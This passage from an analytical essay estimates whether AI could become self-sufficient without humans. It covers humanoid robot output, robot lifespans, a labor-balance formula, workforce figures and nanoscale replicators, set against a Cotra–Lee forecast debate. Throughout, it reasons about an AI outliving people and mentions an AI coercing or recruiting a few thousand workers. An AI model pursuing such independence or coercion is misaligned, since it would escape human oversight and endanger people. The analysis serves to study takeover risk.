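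In 1943, American planes bombed Schweinfurt, a German city that made about half of the country's ball bearings. German engineers used up stocks, moved production to other sites, imported bearings from Sweden and replaced ball bearings with plain ones where they could. After the war, an American survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably reduced essential war production. The Germans still had skilled designers, other factories and a foreign supplier, but an AI would have to make its substitutions without an outside supplier and test them on machines it depended on.

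## How many robots, and how many people, the work requires

An industry with fewer products and simpler plants would still need workers to dig ore, clear jams and change bearings. Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people do the work that sustains today's AI systems. In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly machines could take over that work and how many people would still be doing it just before machines could do it all.

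### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and she writes in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are judgments that aren't based on a study of the supply chain.

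Cotra expects AIs to take over AI research before they take over production. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that AIs will be able to do some AI research on their own within a couple of years, will matter more to it than people do a couple of years later, and will do better without people within another year. The resulting AIs could learn mining or chipmaking from far less data than current systems need. She thinks taking over production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

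Robots have spread more slowly than Lee expected. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's wheeled delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough, and he suspects that thin profits and the need for repairs and human help held the robots back. He estimates that after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or billion cheap, repairable ones he has in mind.

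Much of the disagreement is about whether current robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Cotra leans toward software. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their hands, batteries and durability are also inadequate, and even with better software, worn motors would still need replacing. Cotra's forecast also allows for a very capable AI inventing microscopic machines, which would require few robots.

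They also disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could at some stage do nearly everything while a few thousand people did the rest. She thinks the number matters because an AI might be able to coerce or recruit a few thousand people, but would find a million much harder to control. Lee expects at least many thousands and perhaps hundreds of millions, because the remaining jobs are in so many places. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings, and he doubts that humanoid robots will take over such jobs soon. For most tasks, a simpler robot can do 90% of the work more cheaply if a person brings it the parts.

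Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five employees. A thousand people could therefore staff 200 sites, and ten million could staff two million. China alone has more than three million manufacturing firms, most of them small, so Lee's higher numbers are reasonable for an economy like the present one. An AI that needed only 2,000 sites could manage with about 10,000 people, or fewer if crews traveled between sites and a stopped plant could wait a day for them. Supplying these people with food and other goods would take more workers. The disagreement depends on how many sites a minimal industry would need, which nobody has counted.

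### The workforce today

American employment statistics show where the physical work is. The approximate figures for 2024 are:

| Sector | Employees |
|---|---|
| Mining, oil and gas, and logging | 0.6 million |
| Electricity, gas and water utilities | 0.6 million |
| Manufacturing | 13 million |
| Construction | 8 million |
| Transportation and warehousing | 7 million |

About 6 million Americans work in installation, maintenance and repair, but many of them already appear in the table. Mining and utilities employ only about 4% of the 29 million people it covers. Most of the labor goes into making, building and moving things, so shortening the list of products would probably save more work than finding better ore.

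Most of these people serve consumers, and many others work abroad to supply American factories. Dividing spending on AI by output per worker gives one estimate of how many people support it. The world's 3.5 billion or so workers produce roughly $115 trillion a year, or about $33,000 each. If the world spent $500 billion a year on chips, data centers and the electricity to run them, that would take the output of about 15 million average workers. If workers in the relevant industries produced $100,000 each, it would take 5 million. Cotra's guess of tens of millions looks somewhat high by this method, but not unreasonable.

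The method does not fully answer her question of how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Suppose a copper mine sells 1% of its output to data center builders. The calculation counts 1% of its miners, but the mine may not be able to operate with 1% of its crew. But the AIs do not need that mine if they can buy copper elsewhere.

It has no such choice with advanced chips. TSMC, which makes most of them, has more than 80,000 employees, and its supplier ASML has more than 40,000. If only 5,000 people remained in the whole supply chain, machines would have to replace at least 96% of the workers at these two companies. Some of those workers develop or sell new products, and an AI that kept using existing chip designs could do without that work.

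### How many people modern technology needs

In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross suggested that maintaining the current level of technology takes between 100 million and one billion people. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his reasoning for the upper figure, which counts nearly everyone in North America and the European Union, plus Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones.

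Stross based the lower figure on the number of specialties. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces his examples. Civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. A niche with only 500 experts needs about 20 new trainees a year to replace those who leave, plus people to train them. These examples make a large number plausible, but they do not add up to 100 million.

Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* starts with an American population of 400 million (the actual figure is closer to 340 million). It adds 100 million people abroad who produce the country's imports and another 100 million who support those people, for a total of about 600 million. Erasmatazz's *The Economics of Colonization* notes that the United States of 1830 was fairly self-sufficient with 12 million people, and concludes that a society at that technological level would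 need about as many.

All these estimates are based mainly on economies that nobody had tried to make small. They also count children, retired people and the farmers who feed everyone. Stross's argument about training hardly applies to an AI that has already learned a specialty, since it can run another copy of itself instead of training 20 people a year. It would still need enough robots to do the physical work.

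Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, answered Stross with a theory from anthropology about why small, isolated populations lose complicated skills. In the best-known model, apprentices copy the most skilled craftsman imperfectly, and a large group is more likely to include someone who matches or surpasses him. Farrell warned that the argument seemed to rest more on modeling than on evidence. An AI would not lose skills this way if it had stored them as software, because it can copy a file exactly, but exact copying would not supply skills it had never learned.

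### Humanoid robots in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production is now several times faster. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, while *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives 19,100. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (IT Home, 2026) reports another 16,000 in the third quarter and a total of more than 38,000 for the first three quarters. The world therefore has perhaps 60,000 humanoid robots, far fewer than the millions of bodies that Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI civilization would need.

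Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The rise has begun, but most of the robots do not do the work an industry needs. Counterpoint Research attributes over 60% of shipments in the first half to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 13% and 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but a commercial robot might greet visitors or perform in a show. IT Home says that guides and other service robots accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, and that uses in factories and warehouses were still at the trial stage. However, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking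 will account for 72% of installations in 2027.

The supply of precision gearboxes would limit a sudden expansion of humanoid production. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, a type used in joints that bear a lot of weight. Current factories make about three million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else buys any. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and might be making 5 million to 10 million. Human workers would still run the factories in these scenarios.

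The number of robots in service also depends on how long they last. Building 500,000 a year sustains a fleet of one million if each robot lasts two years, or five million if each lasts ten.

### How long the robots last

Makers usually report how many hours their robots have operated, not how long they last. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation over about six months, with few hardware failures. The forearm failed most often. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not say how well the robots had met their performance targets. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total at customers' sites. If there were 50 robots, they would have averaged only about 1,300 hours each.

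IIoT World also reports that AgiBot's G2 worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break, with a success rate of 99.9%. If it did one task every 30 seconds, it would have failed about 17 times, or once every eight hours. In an industry without people, other robots would have to fix any failure that the G2 could not fix on its own. Even a factory that is reliable 99% of the time loses about five hours a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*.

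*China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) assumes a two-year life for Unitree's G1, one of the cheapest humanoids. The G1 carries light containers for 10 to 15 minutes, then cools for 5 to 10, so it works 50% to 67% of the time. Two shifts a day, 250 days a year, would give it about 4,000 to 5,300 working hours before it wears out. Two shifts every day of the year would give it up to 7,800. These figures depend on the paper's cautious assumptions, and nobody has yet measured how long a large group of G1s lasts in this kind of work.

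Heavier or more delicate work might wear robots out sooner. In *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (GMT8 Press, 2025), the chairman of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng says that humanoids wore rapidly when they tightened screws in factory tests, and estimates that one robot hand costs as much as employing a worker for several years. Fixed robot arms appear to last much longer. Their makers claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, though Sickler doubts that customers see such results in *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (2019). An AI could therefore save its humanoids for jobs that fixed machines cannot reach.

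Robot hands have improved quickly. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* reports 1X's claim that its hand equals or exceeds human performance in fine manipulation, such as picking up single screws and plugging in a charger. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has made over 15,000 hands and now offers one with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. If such claims are correct, they weaken Lee's doubts about dexterity, but they do not establish how many screws a hand can tighten before it fails.

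More capable hands also take more work to build. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière calculate that hands this complex could triple the number of gearboxes a robot needs. Lee suggests it would be cheaper to fit machines with bigger knobs so that clumsy robots can use them.

### The labor balance

Robots spend some of their working time keeping other robots in service. Suppose that each hour of robot work creates *r* hours of repair, and that a robot takes *k* hours to make and works for *L* hours before it wears out. The share of robot time left for everything else is

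1 − *r* − *k*/*L*.

The hours in *k* must include work at suppliers, from the mine to the gearbox factory. The hours in *r* must include making spare parts and supplying the robots' electricity. The remaining share must go to operating and rebuilding the equipment that serves the AI, such as its data centers and chip plants.

Final assembly is a small part of *k*. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, that is 8 to 24 hours of labor per robot. Agility's plan for 500 workers to make 10,000 robots a year implies about 100 hours per robot.

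The price of a robot's parts gives a rough estimate of the labor suppliers put into them. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the parts in a G1 cost $8,976. If half of that eventually pays wages, and wages average $6 an hour along a mainly Chinese supply chain, the parts take about 750 hours of labor to make. If all of it pays wages, they take about 1,500. A robot with good hands would take more, as would any robot built by workers slower than people, so a *k* of 2,000 hours is a reasonable assumption. If robots only assembled other robots, as in the highly automated factories that several companies plan, people would still do most of this work.

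A value for *r* is harder to find. The analysts assume a service contract of 15%. If that means 15% of the robot's price each year, and repair work costs about as much per hour as manufacturing, two years of service takes 0.3 × 2,000 = 600 hours. Over a life of 5,000 hours, that makes *r* 0.12. Setting *r* at 0.2 allows for electricity and unexpected faults. With *k* at 2,000 and *L* at 5,000, the useful share is 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4.

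Suppose that the rest of the industry needs as much labor as a million people provide, or 2 billion hours a year, and that each robot works 5,000 hours a year at human speed. The number of robots depends strongly on how long they last:

| Working life of a robot | Useful share of its time | Robots needed | Robots built each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 hours | −11.1 | No number is enough | – |
| 2,500 hours | 0 | No number is enough | – |
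| 3,000 hours | 0.13 | 3 million | 5 million |
| 5,000 hours | 0.4 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 hours | 0.6 | 670,000 | 330,000 |
| 20,000 hours | 0.7 | 570,000 | 140,000 |

Extending a robot's working life from 3,000 to 5,000 hours cuts the number of robots needed by two-thirds. Beyond 10,000 hours, further gains matter much less. Today's gearbox factories could support only the fleets in the last two rows of the table. If robots worked at half human speed, the useful work would take twice as many hours. Making and repairing robots would also take longer, and a robot that lasts 5,000 hours would have no time left for useful work.

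Growth would take still more labor. If every robot in the 5,000-hour row wore out at the end of the year, the fleet would have to build two new robots for each old one to double in size. That would take 4,000 of each robot's 5,000 hours, and repairs would take the other 1,000.

### Robots that break down every week

Lee remarked that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week, because it could constantly repair or replace them. This works while a much larger industry supplies the replacements. A base that had to make its own replacements would fail whether it had a thousand such robots or a million, because the formula does not depend on fleet size.

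Replacing a thousand robots every week would take 52,000 new ones a year, about as many as the world is likely to produce in 2026. At 2,000 hours each, making them would take 104 million hours, but a thousand robots working day and night would provide fewer than 9 million. A small base might do even worse because it couldn't mass-produce its robots.

Weekly repairs are much less of a problem if only one part fails. If a new elbow motor takes 20 hours to make, including its materials, and 5 hours to fit, weekly failures add 25/168, or about 0.15, to *r*. A robot that otherwise lasted 5,000 hours would still have a useful share of 0.25. Lee's robots could therefore sustain a small base if their breakdowns were predictable and took little work to repair. The base would still need a factory for elbow motors, and someone or something able to diagnose the fault and replace the motor.

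### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The labor balance assumes that the robots know how to do the work. Lee doubts this most for chip factories, where much of the skill is not written down. He suspects that routine work there is already automated and that the remaining staff are needed mainly for repairs and for their knowledge. If so, robots that replaced only their manual work would save little.

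Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge. Her reply is convincing for chip factories, because TSMC cannot expand fast enough to meet demand for AI chips. It is weaker for the many small suppliers of seals, solvents or polishing powder, where there is less profit in automating a few experts. For jobs like these, she relies on general-purpose robots and AIs that can learn by trial and error.

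Fogbank, a classified material in American nuclear warheads, shows why training on what experts do may not be enough. The United States stopped making it in 1989. When the weapons program needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who had worked on it was gone. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material did not behave properly. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually discovered that the modern process removed an impurity present in the original raw material. The original workers had not known that the impurity was essential to Fogbank.

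An AI trained on those workers could have repeated every step and still failed once its raw material became purer. But the engineers did find the cause by experiment, as Cotra expects AIs to do, though it took them several years. If a chip plant needed 20 rounds of changes and each batch of wafers took three months, learning to run it would take five years. Running several experiments at once could shorten this, provided the AI had enough machines and working chips to last until it succeeded.

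### Living on inherited equipment

An AI that outlived people would not need all these skills immediately. It could put off making spare parts while its robots could still fit ones stored in warehouses.

This changes the labor balance enough to make Lee's robots, which last a week, viable for a while. If the parts already existed, building a robot might take only the 100 hours of assembly implied by Agility's plan. With *k* at 100 and *r* still at 0.2, even a robot that lasted 168 hours would have a useful share of 0.2. But keeping a thousand such robots running would use 52,000 sets of parts a year. If the AI had to take the parts from the world's 60,000 humanoids, the supply would last about 14 months. Reusing parts that had not failed would extend it, but only until the elbow motors ran out.

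Today's robots would not be enough to start with. If all 60,000 lasted 5,000 hours, they could provide 300 million hours of work, about as much as 150,000 people do in a year. TSMC's employees alone work that much in less than two years. An AI would therefore need either many more robots before people disappeared or some other way to get work done while it built more.

With enough robots, the AI could choose the plants that were easiest to run and take the others apart for spares. If it needed one power station and inherited ten identical ones, each with ten years of operation left, running them one after another would give it a century of electricity, provided the idle stations did not deteriorate. But seals harden, steel rusts and roofs leak, so some of the robots would have to maintain the idle stations. Stored chips could last for decades, but the motors and gearboxes they control might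 not.

Scrap would postpone some of the hardest work for much longer. An electric furnace can turn old cars and bridges into new steel, so a small industry could go without iron mines and blast furnaces for centuries. But the furnace uses up a kilogram or two of graphite electrode for every ton it melts. Once the stored electrodes ran out, the AI would have to make its own, which would require suitable carbon and an oven that can heat it to nearly 3,000 degrees Celsius.

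## Whether microscopic or biological machines would need far less

Bacteria reproduce without furnaces, gearboxes or chip plants, so self-replication does not always require a large industry. The gut bacterium *E. coli* weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself in 20 minutes in a nutrient broth. Other bacteria live on sunlight, gases and dissolved minerals. Robots need a large industry because they are made of metals, magnets and chips from many different industrial plants. An AI that used another kind of machine might avoid much of that industry.

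### How small a cell can be

In a workshop report first published in 1999, biologists convened by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how small a free-living cell could be. According to Freitas and Merkle, the biologists settled on a diameter of about 250 nanometers (billionths of a meter), give or take 50. Such a cell would need 250 to 450 kinds of protein, along with the genes and molecular machinery to make them. NASA's 100-ton lunar seed would weigh about 10²² times as much.

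Cells, like factories, need more equipment to reach higher closure, so a cell can be smaller if its surroundings supply more of what it needs. The biochemist Michael Adams, a workshop participant, calculated that 250 genes would fit into a cell 172 nanometers across, but it would have to take in all its amino acids, fatty acids and DNA building blocks ready-made, as vitamin parts. The ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus* makes these molecules itself from carbon dioxide, water and minerals. It is about 600 nanometers across and has at least 1,700 genes, roughly four to seven times the workshop's minimum.

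Freitas and Merkle doubt that a fully autonomous mechanical replicator could be much smaller than 100 nanometers, though they add that nobody had seriously studied the question.

### What cells do not make

No known organism makes metallic aluminum or the pure silicon in chips. Organisms can make fine patterns, such as the glass shells of single-celled algae called diatoms, which have pores far narrower than a thousandth of a millimeter, but these shells contain no transistors or wiring.

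Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, his analysis of energy systems, that the fastest microscopic algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours. But he points out that they cannot generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold a large stable structure, and concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy.

Larger plants can do a little more. Trees form big structures and store energy for decades. Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations, and rubber trees could supply rubber for the seals that deteriorate in storage. An AI might replace a few of its chemical factories with living things, but its robots would have to run plantations, and it would still need metals and chips.

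Biology has produced very efficient computers. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while the H100 servers in the earlier calculation use about 400 watts to supply the computing power that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain's. But nobody knows how to run a current AI model on living neurons, and single cells are even less suited to running one. The DNA of *E. coli* holds about 1.2 megabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Although a larger amount of DNA could store the model, a bacterium has no way to run it.

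A population of cells could survive for billions of years without sustaining an AI. To sustain one, the cells would have to build or maintain computers, which natural cells do not do.

### Why smaller machines could copy themselves faster

Engineers have also proposed mechanical replicators about as small as cells, whose main advantage would be speed. Freitas and Merkle reason that the tip of a robot arm can move at about the same speed whatever the arm's size, but a smaller arm has less distance to cover. At one meter per second, a one-meter arm takes a second to cross its own length, while a 100-nanometer arm takes a ten-millionth of a second.

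Two machines of the same design at different scales need the same number of movements to build a copy. The copying time is then proportional to the machine's length, or to the cube root of its mass. Freitas and Merkle found a slightly weaker trend in living things, with time rising as the fourth root of mass. Shrinking every dimension of a machine by a factor of a million reduces its mass by a factor of 10¹⁸. The smaller machine would copy itself a million times faster by the cube-root rule and about 32,000 times faster by the fourth-root rule.

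How fast a machine replicates depends on more than its size. Suthakorn's robot copies itself unusually fast for its mass because it is simple and receives finished modules. By contrast, a microscopic assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed would take at least a thousand times as long to replicate as organisms of the same mass. They think later designs could be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms of the same size, but a machine would have to replicate at least 10,000 times faster than their design to beat organisms by that much in speed.

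### Four seconds for an arm

In 1992, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a robot arm that would be 100 nanometers long and 30 wide, with 49 parts and about 4 million atoms. It would hold a molecular fragment against a workpiece in the right place for the two to bond. In their survey, Freitas and Merkle calculate that at its intended rate of a million atoms a second, the arm could assemble its own mass in about four seconds. They compare this with the chipmaking machine that needs 24 days to make its own mass in chips, about half a million times as long.

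The four-second figure is a design calculation, since nobody has built the arm. The comparison is also uneven, because neither number is a replication time. The chip machine makes chips, not copies of itself, and the four-second figure covers only the arm. Freitas and Merkle state that the count of 4 million atoms leaves out the base, the controls and the power supply.

Drexler also sketched a complete replicator, a tube about the size of a very small bacterium. It has two arms, a computer, a motor, machinery for fuel and raw materials, and a tape of instructions that takes up most of the interior. The whole machine has about a billion atoms. The two arms account for less than 1% of them, and the four-second figure leaves out the rest.

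J. Storrs Hall models replicators of this kind in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*. A machine that takes *s* operations to build and has *n* arms, each performing *a* operations per second, needs *s*/(*na*) seconds to copy itself. Drexler's tube would take 10⁹/(2 × 10⁶) = 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Doubling the number of arms does not shorten the copying time if it also doubles the number of operations needed to build the machine.

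The three designs depend on different supplies:

| Drexler's design | Size | Calculated time | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 4 million atoms | 4 seconds to assemble its own mass | Base, controls, power and molecular fragments |
| Tube replicator | 1 billion atoms | Under 15 minutes to copy itself | A special chemical bath that supplies fuel and raw materials |
| Desktop factory | 1 kilogram | About 1 hour to copy itself, if it can make all its own components | A solution of small organic molecules |

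According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler regarded free-floating replicators like the tube as thought experiments and expected specialized factories to be more efficient. In the desktop factory, tiny machines make blocks and larger machines join them into bigger blocks, through ten stages in all. Freitas and Merkle note that the factory could copy itself only if it had parts closure, the ability to make all its own parts, which nobody has shown it would have.

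The chemical solution also requires an industry. A factory that copies itself every hour uses at least its own weight in suitable molecules every hour, or nearly 9 tons a year for each kilogram of factory. A plant that purified these molecules from air, wood or oil might be simpler than a steelworks, but it would probably weigh far more than a kilogram. An AI that only needed to replace worn equipment could run the desktop factory slowly and use much less material.

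Chemists have disputed whether such arms could work. In a published 2003 exchange, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that an arm could not control all the atoms around a reaction and that some would stick to the arm. Drexler replied that ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in cells, manage without such control. Smalley answered that natural molecular machines work in water, and that biology cannot make silicon crystals or steel. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient this kind of manufacturing might become.

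If Drexler's factory worked as designed, it could be the smallest industry considered here, because it would make computers with the same equipment it uses for everything else. A conventional machine industry needs a separate chip plant, and a biological industry cannot grow the chips it needs.

### Days or weeks

Researchers have used the growth rates of living things to estimate how fast advanced machines could multiply. *The Industrial Explosion* places nanotechnology in a third stage, after AI-directed human labor and robot factories. It argues that small things grow faster partly because they have more surface for their volume, and so can take in more material per kilogram. Bacteria can double within hours, but Forethought considers them too simple to rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought therefore treats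 a doubling time of days or weeks as a reasonable upper limit on speed.

Forethought checks this by assuming that robots become easier to make with experience. Its calculation starts with a doubling time of one year today, and production grows a billionfold before sunlight limits the number of robots. The doubling time falls to a few days under cautious assumptions and a few hours under moderate ones. Under aggressive assumptions, it falls below one second. No factory could process solid material that fast, so the method can't be trusted when extrapolated this far.

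*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar comparison. Fruit flies can digest food and have specialized tools and limbs for handling objects, yet under ideal conditions their biomass can double in less than a week. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in under two days, and one species of bacterium in under ten minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industry might escape the predators, diseases and food shortages that hold back animals, and that engineers can plan ahead in ways evolution cannot, but they do not claim that industry would grow as fast as these organisms.

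Fruit flies are a weak model for a self-sufficient industry because they rely on other organisms for much of their chemistry. They feed on yeast and rotting fruit, and they cannot make several amino acids or the sterols in their cell membranes. Duckweed is a better model because it grows from light, carbon dioxide, water and minerals, though neither organism has to extract metal from rock.

Fast doubling also becomes harder as a population grows. Outdoor ponds produce at most about 25 grams of dry algae per square meter a day. At that rate, ten grams of algae on a square meter could double in about ten hours, while a kilogram on the same area would need 40 days because most of it would be in shade. Tiny solar-powered machines would shade one another too.

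Nanotechnology also would not eliminate the energy needed to store and move power. Binder's lightweight solar system would generate the energy used to make it in ten days, or in under two without batteries and a long power line, not counting the energy needed to build the factories. He expects a nanotechnological economy that still sends power across a country to double in weeks, because the same physics limits its batteries and wires. He could not rule out a doubling time of several days if every process ran where its power was generated.

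Replication speed matters less if the AI only needs to survive. A one-kilogram factory needs 17 doublings to exceed 100 tons, which takes 17 hours at Drexler's rate or four months at one doubling a week. An AI with decades of spare parts could wait for either. Faster replication would mainly help it rebuild after an accident.

The starting weight may also be a poor guide to the size of the industry needed. Forethought suggests that tiny replicators might switch from copying themselves to building more complex machines, either under certain conditions or on instructions from an AI. If they built ordinary mines and chip plants, the resulting industry would be large even though it started from a very small replicator.

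Small replicators would also have to keep doing what the AI wanted. *E. coli* makes an error in its DNA about once in a thousand divisions, so a thousand-liter tank with 10¹⁵ cells would produce about a trillion new mutations per generation. Engineered microbes can stop making a product and then outgrow the ones that still make it. Manufacturers deal with this by starting again from frozen stock, and an AI could do the same. Drexler calculates that his arm might misplace only one molecule in 10¹⁵. At that rate, about one copy of the tube in a million would contain an error. But Freitas and Merkle warn that if a design allows any useful mutations, microscopic replicators could evolve much faster than large ones.

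### Developing the first one

The smallest working replicator could be far smaller than the smallest industry able to develop it. Freitas and Merkle expect the first molecular assembler to be large and very slow, because it would have to move big components to place each tiny part. Freitas suggested in 1996 that a replicator works most efficiently when the parts it handles are about the same size as its own parts. An assembler with molecular parts would therefore be ideal for handling molecules, but someone has to make the first one with larger tools.

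Experience with cells suggests that even copying an existing design is hard. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States reported a bacterium with a synthetic set of 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. The team did not know what 149 of them did. It also had to put the synthetic DNA into a living cell, so the first cell's membrane and protein-making machinery came from nature. The project depended on outside suppliers of chemicals, enzymes and instruments, so making even this tiny organism required a large part of modern industry.

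Cotra and Lee disagree about how much a very capable AI would change this. Cotra thinks a biologically inspired technology might make AI self-sufficient before robots do. She imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological replicators, and she finds it hard to cap the probability at a very low number. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably find something, but thinks it could plausibly take a different technological approach and decades of work. He compares the problem to flight. Airplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch.

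Lee's comparison is good evidence that people can go a long time without being able to copy something found in nature. It is weaker evidence about how long an AI would need, since airlines have little reason to build artificial birds. More thinking could reduce the number of experiments, as Cotra expects, but growing cells and building instruments would still take time. Neither Lee nor Cotra estimates how much equipment the research would require.

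In Cotra's scenario, people still do some of the laboratory work, so the AI could draw on the whole world economy until its replicator was ready. An AI that lost its human workers before then would have to do the research in the laboratories left behind. Many enzymes would spoil within a few years, or sooner if the freezers lost power, and the AI would need robots skilled enough to make new ones. Its stored chips might last for decades. Before they ran out, the replicators would have to make new computers or build a factory that could.
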